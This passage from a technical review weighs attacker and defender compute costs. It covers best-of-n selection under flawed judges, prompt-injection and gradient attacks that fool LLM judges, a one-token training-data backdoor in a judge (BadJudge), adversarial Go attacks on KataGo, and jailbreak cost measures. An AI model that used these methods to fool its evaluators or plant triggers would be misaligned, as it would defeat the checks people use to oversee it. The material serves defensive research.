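The simplest remedy is to stop at the $n$ where true quality peaks. Khalaf and colleagues' method, HedgeTune, estimates that point from a sample of answers that have both the judge's score and a trusted rating, for example from a stronger but more expensive judge. It converts each score to a percentile $u$ between 0 and 1, estimates the true quality $r(u)$ at each percentile and solves

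$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1+n\log u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0,$$

which holds where a slightly larger pool would neither raise nor lower average quality.

Average quality can have more than one turning point, although the researchers state that it has at most one for any bounded, non-negative function $r$. If $r(u) = u - u^{10} + u^{1000}$, for example, average quality rises from 0.41 at $n = 1$ to 0.52 at $n = 3$, falls to 0.17 at $n = 90$ and climbs to 0.91 at $n = 10{,}000$. A solution at small $n$ may therefore not be the best one. The right $n$ can also vary from prompt to prompt, and Huang and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to know in practice.

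The system can also keep the large pool but rely less on the highest score. In soft best-of-n, it picks answer $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r_i}$, where $r_i$ is the answer's score. A large $\lambda$ gives ordinary best-of-n, and with $\lambda = 0$ the system ignores the judge. In Khalaf and colleagues' artificial test, where the judge was wrong only about its top 5% of answers, soft selection with the best $\lambda$ gave about 10% higher quality than ordinary best-of-n from around 50 answers.

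Huang and colleagues' pessimistic method limits how much a high score can increase an answer's chance of winning. It first scores the pool and finds a cutoff $\lambda$ for which

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\left(0,\frac{r_i-\lambda}{\beta}\right)=1,$$

where $\beta$ sets the degree of caution. It then goes through the answers in random order and accepts each with a probability proportional to the amount by which its score exceeds the cutoff. The first accepted answer is the result.

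Suppose 999 of every 1,000 answers score 0.5 and the other one is flawed but scores 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the cutoff is about 0.4, so the flawed answer gets six times the weight of an ordinary one. The method then returns a flawed answer about 0.6% of the time, no matter how large the pool is. Ordinary best-of-n returns a flawed answer 63% of the time at $n = 1{,}000$.

The table shows how much each method changed Phi-3-Mini's accuracy when the method could use up to 8,192 answers. MMLU here means the mathematics and chemistry questions from a large multi-subject exam.

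| Judge and its size | GSM8K, best-of-n | GSM8K, pessimistic | MMLU, best-of-n | MMLU, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% | −5.6% | −0.7% |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% | +7.6% | +14.3% |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% | +25.4% | +24.5% |
| Armo-RM, 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% | +16.2% | +21.1% |

Pessimism clearly helped with the weakest judge on GSM8K, but many of the other differences are within the margin of error. The comparison also favours pessimism, because the researchers chose the best $\beta$ for each case but tested best-of-n only at its largest pool of answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports a similar benefit from another pessimistic method. Its accuracy on GSM8K kept improving with $n$, while ordinary best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell.

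### More judges and exact checkers

Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar studied eight language-model judges and found that a third of 11,015 wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of them. A majority vote then makes some errors more certain. Let $T_k$ and $F_k$ be the rates at which a majority of $k$ judge calls accepts correct and wrong answers. For a given task, voting lowers the share of accepted answers that are correct whenever

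$$\frac{F_k}{F_1} > \frac{T_k}{T_1}.$$

On the mathematics problems, calling the judge nine times instead of once raised the share of wrong answers it accepted from 50.7% to 53.4% and the share of correct ones from 93.1% to 95.5%. The final success rate barely changed. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the judge accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers with nine calls and slightly more correct ones. This raised the success rate by 1.2 percentage points with four candidate answers and 4.8 points with 64.

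An exact checker never accepts a wrong answer. A proof checker, for example, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, so $f$ is zero and the ceiling in Iyengar's formula rises to 100%. If the checker sometimes rejects a valid proof or fails to finish checking it, the system can generate more proofs. Stroebl and colleagues contrast proof checkers with software tests, which check a program only on the inputs that someone thought to include. But most tasks have no exact checker, and even a valid proof is useless if the formal statement it proves does not express what the user wanted.

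### When an adversary chooses the error

In the worked example, the flaw appears by chance in one of every 1,000 answers. An attacker who can influence the answers can make it much more common, for example by planting text in a web page that the model reads. If the share of flawed answers rises from 0.1% to 10%, a pool of ten contains at least one flawed answer 65% of the time. Pessimistic selection with the same scores and $\beta = 0.1$ returns a flawed answer 55% of the time. Small pools and pessimism both rely on badly misjudged answers being rare, so a pool size or $\beta$ that works on ordinary answers may fail under attack.

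An attacker who can submit a candidate directly doesn't need sampling to find a flaw in the judge. Attackers can do this when a language model picks among search results or software tools supplied by outsiders. *Optimization-based Prompt Injection Attack to LLM-as-a-Judge* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) presents JudgeDeceiver, which adds an optimised sequence of text to the attacker's candidate so that the judge selects it whatever the other candidates are. If the attack works as intended, adding more honest candidates doesn't help. The attacker also needs little access. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) describes a setting in which attackers can change only their own answer, and cannot see the rival answers or alter the judge's instructions.

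How a judge evaluates answers affects how easy it is to fool. In *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, Raina and colleagues (2024) found short phrases that could earn any text the maximum score, even from judges they had not used to find the phrases. Judges were much more vulnerable when they scored each answer than when they compared answers. But the order of the answers can sway a comparison, as Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026) note in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*.

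Judges that score each step of an argument can be just as easy to exploit. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, used the internal gradients of three such judges to find 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed mathematical solutions. The average score from the smallest judge, with 1.5 billion parameters, rose from 0.24 to 0.95. The same tokens raised the average from 0.31 to 0.92 on problems from another year's competition. A seven-billion-parameter judge from the same family resisted much better, and its average rose from 0.29 to at most 0.35.

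Scores from the third judge, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, fell from 0.66 to 0.44 after the attack. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this to its scoring rule, which rates a solution by its worst step. But the optimiser was meant to raise the score, so its failure is weak evidence that no successful attack exists. In another test, the same judge often still gave a solution a high score after the researchers replaced the question with an unrelated one.

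An attacker may also be able to plant the flaw while the judge is being trained. In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) altered 1% of a judge's training data so that a single token in an answer triggered a high score. This tripled the score of the attacker's model, and the judge gave it the highest possible score 81.2% of the time. The attacker with the weakest access they studied could only poison material on the web, but still raised the score by 20%.

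Developers can search for a judge's flaws before using it. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model to produce answers that fool a reward model, then added those answers to the reward model's training data. The retrained judges were harder to exploit, and language models trained with them performed better. Tseng and colleagues' defended Go programs also resisted the attacks they had trained on, but lost to new ones. A retrained judge therefore needs to be tested against a new attacker trained to exploit it.

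## What attackers and defenders each have to spend

Attackers can usually look for a new flaw after a defender fixes an old one, so it matters how much each side spends each time. Attack success rates don't measure this. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., 2026) compares a model that complies with a harmful request on the first attempt with one that complies on the tenth. If the test allows ten attempts, both have an attack success rate of 100%. Security engineers use a different measure for computer systems, the work factor, which is the effort it takes to break in.

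Some costs arise once and others recur. An attacker trains an adversary or writes a jailbreak once, but a defender who relies on search or reasoning pays for it at every decision. Suppose an attack costs $T$ to develop and $a$ to carry out, and succeeds with probability $w$. An attacker who uses it $n$ times pays

$$\frac{1}{w}\left(\frac{T}{n}+a\right)$$

for each success. The more often the attacker reuses the attack, the less $T$ matters. The defender pays for extra computation even on decisions that nobody is attacking. As a rough test, the defence is worth buying if it adds more to the attacker's costs than to the defender's. It can also pay for itself by making an attack cost more than the attacker stands to gain.

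### The cost of finding the Go attacks

Wang and colleagues measured training compute in GPU-days, each a day's work by one Nvidia V100 chip. The pass adversary took about 20 GPU-days and the cyclic adversary 2,223, while KataGo had taken at least 15,881. The 14% figure is the cyclic adversary's compute divided by KataGo's. Tseng and colleagues later raised the estimate for KataGo to 21,681, which lowers the figure to 10%.

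Much less compute would have been enough to produce a strong attack. The cyclic adversary won 65% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits after 750 GPU-days of training, and 94% after 1,206. The remaining 1,017 GPU-days raised its win rate only to 95.7%, but they also included the most compute-intensive part of its curriculum, which went up to 131,072 visits.

Training an adversary takes more compute when the victim searches more. The victim searches before each of its moves, so the compute needed for a training game is roughly proportional to the victim's visits. The cyclic adversary trained on fewer than 2% as many games as KataGo but used 14% as much compute, or about eight times as much per game than KataGo's training did. Tseng and colleagues saw the same effect with the atari adversary, where quadrupling the victim's visits took slightly more than four times the compute. At high search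 budgets, they usually raised the win rate an adversary needed before facing a stronger victim from 75% to 90%, so that it learned more from games that took less compute before moving on to those that took more.

Extra search therefore increases the compute needed to develop an attack. But if the attacker trains against the victim's full search budget, doubling that budget doubles the compute needed for real games as well as training games. The defender's total compute still overtakes the attacker's after the same number of real games as before. The attacker needs even less compute if an attack trained at a low budget also works at a high one, as the cyclic attack did at 76 times its largest training budget.

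### The adversary's own search

The cyclic adversary needs little search. Against KataGo at 4,096 visits, it did best with 128 to 600 visits a move. More visits didn't help and may have hurt, so Wang and colleagues suggest that its strategy does not depend on looking further ahead.

The adversary can use far less computation than KataGo during a game. One evaluation takes about 33 billion arithmetic operations with KataGo's network and 0.7 billion with the adversary's. Tseng and colleagues estimate that about half of the adversary's 600 visits run KataGo's network to predict its replies, so the adversary uses about 10 trillion operations a move. KataGo at ten million visits uses up to 33,000 times as many, and still lost 72% of its games against the adversary.

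The adversary could also use more computation to predict KataGo's replies. Simulating 10 of KataGo's visits per reply saved two of the five winning positions that the adversary had gone on to lose against KataGo at a million visits. This takes about ten times as much computation per prediction, which is still trivial compared with KataGo's own search. Saving all five positions took 100,000 simulated visits per reply. Doing that at only 100 positions in the adversary's search tree takes ten million evaluations, ten times what KataGo used for its move. An attacker might reserve this much computation for a few critical moves, if it could identify them.

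Wang and colleagues suggest reducing the attacker's computation by training a copy of KataGo's network to predict the moves KataGo plays after searching. The attacker would do this training once, and each prediction would then take no more computation than it does without simulating that search. They leave testing the method to future work.

### Attacking again after a defence

Tseng and colleagues' new attacks on the defended KataGo-based programs took between 5% and 26% as much compute to train as the victims did. These percentages include the training of any earlier adversary that the new one started from. An attacker who already has the earlier adversary needs only the compute for the additional training, shown in the last column.

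| Victim | Attack | Total attack training, GPU-days | Share of victim's training | Additional training, GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 1,865 | 6% | about 1,700 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring with a nearly fixed inner shape | 4,476 | 13% | 1,098 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Large, oblong ring | 3,671 | 9% | 293 |
| Nine-round victim | Ring around a very small group | 7,337 | 26% | about 5,100 over nine rounds |
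| Nine-round victim | Atari | 1,401 | 5% | about 1,240 |
| Nine-round victim | Stall | 2,434 | 9% | about 210 |
| Transformer | Ring near the centre | 2,632 | 467% | about 410 |

The large-ring attack needed 293 new GPU-days, or 0.7% of the compute used to train the May 2024 network. Adapting the original adversary to the transformer took about 73% of the compute used to train the transformer, but that share is high mainly because the transformer's training was so short, at 563 GPU-days.

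Tseng and colleagues define a program's training-compute robustness as the least compute needed to train an adversary that beats it, provided that the adversary uses no more compute per move than the program does. Nobody can calculate that minimum for Go, so all the figures above are upper limits on the compute needed for a successful attack, and a better training method might find one with less.

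Learning to resist a known attack takes much less compute than finding one. In the nine-round arms race, training the adversaries took 18 times as much compute as training the victims. This would favour the defender if attackers never changed their methods, but a defender who wants protection against new attacks must find them first, and so needs that compute too. Tseng and colleagues therefore recommend developing less compute-intensive ways to find varied attacks.

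### What the language-model grids measure

Zaremba and colleagues plotted many of their results as grids, with the model's reasoning compute along one axis, the attacker's resources along the other, and an attack success rate in each cell. Following one success rate across a grid shows whether the attacker needs more resources to maintain it as the model reasons more. In most of the arithmetic grids, the attacker does need more. In the grid for reworded harmful requests, the resources needed hardly change, because the attacker succeeds within a few attempts at every level of reasoning compute.

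The grids measure the attacker's resources in different units. Adding copies of an instruction to a page in the web test, or lengthening the prompt in the many-example attack, takes the attacker little effort, but the defender may need more computation for the model to read the extra text. Optimising soft tokens takes substantial computation, but the attacker does it once and reuses the result on new problems. The grids therefore show whether reasoning makes an attack harder, but not which side uses more resources.

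The trial with human attackers comes closer to measuring an attacker's effort, because it counts people's attempts. Extra reasoning roughly doubled the attempts needed to find a new prompt, to 22.6 at the highest level. But someone reusing prompts that had worked at other levels would need only about five attempts per success at the highest level. As with the Go adversary, most of the effort goes into finding the attack, which other attackers can then reuse.

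Reasoning added even less to the attacker's work in the 2026 test of GPT-5.6-Terra. An attacker making one attempt on each of many targets would need about 5.7 attempts per success at high effort, compared with 5.2 at low effort. These figures leave out the work of training the attacker, which is done once and would not change with the model's reasoning effort unless the attacker trained again.

### Attack compute against training compute

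*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) more directly compares what attackers and defenders spend, but the defence it tests is adversarial training rather than reasoning. It mostly studies language models with 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters, adapted to classify text, for example as spam or not. The main attack adds ten tokens to the end of the text and uses the model's gradients to improve them step by step.

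On the spam task, the researchers measured how much compute the attacker needed to succeed 2% of the time after different amounts of adversarial training. On a logarithmic chart, the results for each model size lie close to a straight line, which means that

$$A \propto D^{s},$$

where $A$ is the attack compute, $D$ is the defence compute and $s$ is the slope. At every model size, $s$ was below 1. If $s$ were 0.5, for example, the defender would have to spend 100 times as much to make the attacker spend ten times as much.

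Howe and colleagues conclude that attackers have the advantage at the model sizes they studied, but that defenders might overtake them with much larger models, since the lines shift in the defender's favour as models grow. However, the slope compares growth rates, not total compute. The defender does adversarial training once, while this attacker has to optimise new tokens for every input. Over enough inputs, the attacker could use more compute than the defender even with a slope well below 1.

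The attacker may also be able to avoid the defence. Training against text added at the end of a prompt did not reliably protect any model when the attacker put the text at the beginning.

### Counting the attacker's computation

Ehghaghi and colleagues propose reporting the risk of a successful attack as a function of the computation it uses. They estimate that a model with $N$ parameters uses about $2NL$ operations to process $L$ tokens. They add up the operations for the target model, any model that writes the attacks, and the judge that checks the answers. One of their summary measures is the average computation per request at which half the requests have succeeded.

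The experiments used open models with up to eight billion parameters and allowed ten queries per request. The table gives compute, in trillions of operations, for two sizes of Qwen2.5.

| Attack | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters | Success against the larger model within ten queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based search for a suffix | 20.0 | 399.7 | 73% |
| Another model rewrites the prompt | 15.5 | 38.9 | 97% |
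| Ready-made jailbreak templates | 8.2 | 22.8 | 94% |

The gradient attack took 20 times as much compute against the larger model, but much of that increase comes from running a model about 15 times the size. An attacker would have no reason to use it, because the templates took far less compute and worked more often. A defence therefore has to raise the compute needed for the least demanding attack that works. Safety training of another model, Qwen3-4B, raised the compute needed for the template attack by only about 16% and made the gradient attack more successful.

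Attackers can also do the compute-heavy optimisation on a smaller model. Suffixes optimised on the 0.5-billion-parameter model succeeded on 15% of requests to an eight-billion-parameter one. The rate then levelled off, so further optimisation on the small model would probably not have helped much.

The absolute numbers are doubtful. By the paper's own formula, a single call to its judge takes about 32 trillion operations, more than several of the totals it reports. The researchers also did not test adaptive attacks, which would probably reduce the computation needed to break these models.

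Their method can overstate how hard reasoning models are to attack, because it counts every token the target generates as part of the attacker's compute. A model that reasons for ten times as long appears to take more compute to attack, even if it is just as easy to fool. The defender also has to generate this longer reasoning on ordinary requests. A fair comparison would report that compute too, and count how many attempts the attacker needs.

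### Spreading the cost over many uses

KataGo's ten-million-visit games show how a one-off attack cost compares with a cost per decision. Even the shortest of the sample games takes at least 6.4 days of computing on high-end consumer hardware. If a day on that hardware is roughly equal to one GPU-day, KataGo's search costs as much as the adversary's entire training after

$$\frac{2{,}223}{6.4} \approx 350 \text{ games}.$$

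At the measured win rate, the adversary would have won about 250 of them. If it played 10,000 games, its training would average about 0.2 GPU-days a game, compared with 6.4 for KataGo's search. The comparison gets worse for the defender if attacks are rare and KataGo can't distinguish adversaries from other opponents. If one game in 100 is an attack, KataGo uses 640 GPU-days of search for every attacked game, and by the fourth it has used more compute than the adversary's training did.

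Extra computation protects the defender much more against some attacks than others. The next table compares the increase in the defender's compute with the increase in attempts the attacker needs per success, using win rates and attack success rates from earlier sections.

| Victim and attack | Change in the defender's budget | Increase in budget | Increase in attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|
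| Undefended KataGo, cyclic attack | 4,096 to 10 million visits | 2,400 times | 1.35 times |
| KataGo, May 2024, large ring | 4,096 to 65,536 visits | 16 times | 1.3 times |
| Nine-round victim, atari attack | 512 to 4,096 visits | 8 times | 20 times |
| QwQ-32B, injected instructions | 100 to 16,000 tokens | 160 times | 2.6 times |

The attacker's costs rose by a larger factor than the defender's only for the atari attack. Extra computation may still be worth paying for in the other rows, because a few cents' worth of reasoning may prevent an expensive mistake. Failed attempts can also expose an attacker, who may then lose access to the system.

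A defender can limit the extra compute by using it only for high-stakes decisions. Zaremba and colleagues point out that developers can raise a model's reasoning effort for these decisions without retraining it. For example, an agent can reason longer whenever it has read text from a stranger and is about to send money or files. In most of the games KataGo loses to the cyclic attack, it has no similar signal to search longer, because its estimated chance of winning stays near 100% until the ring is nearly captured.
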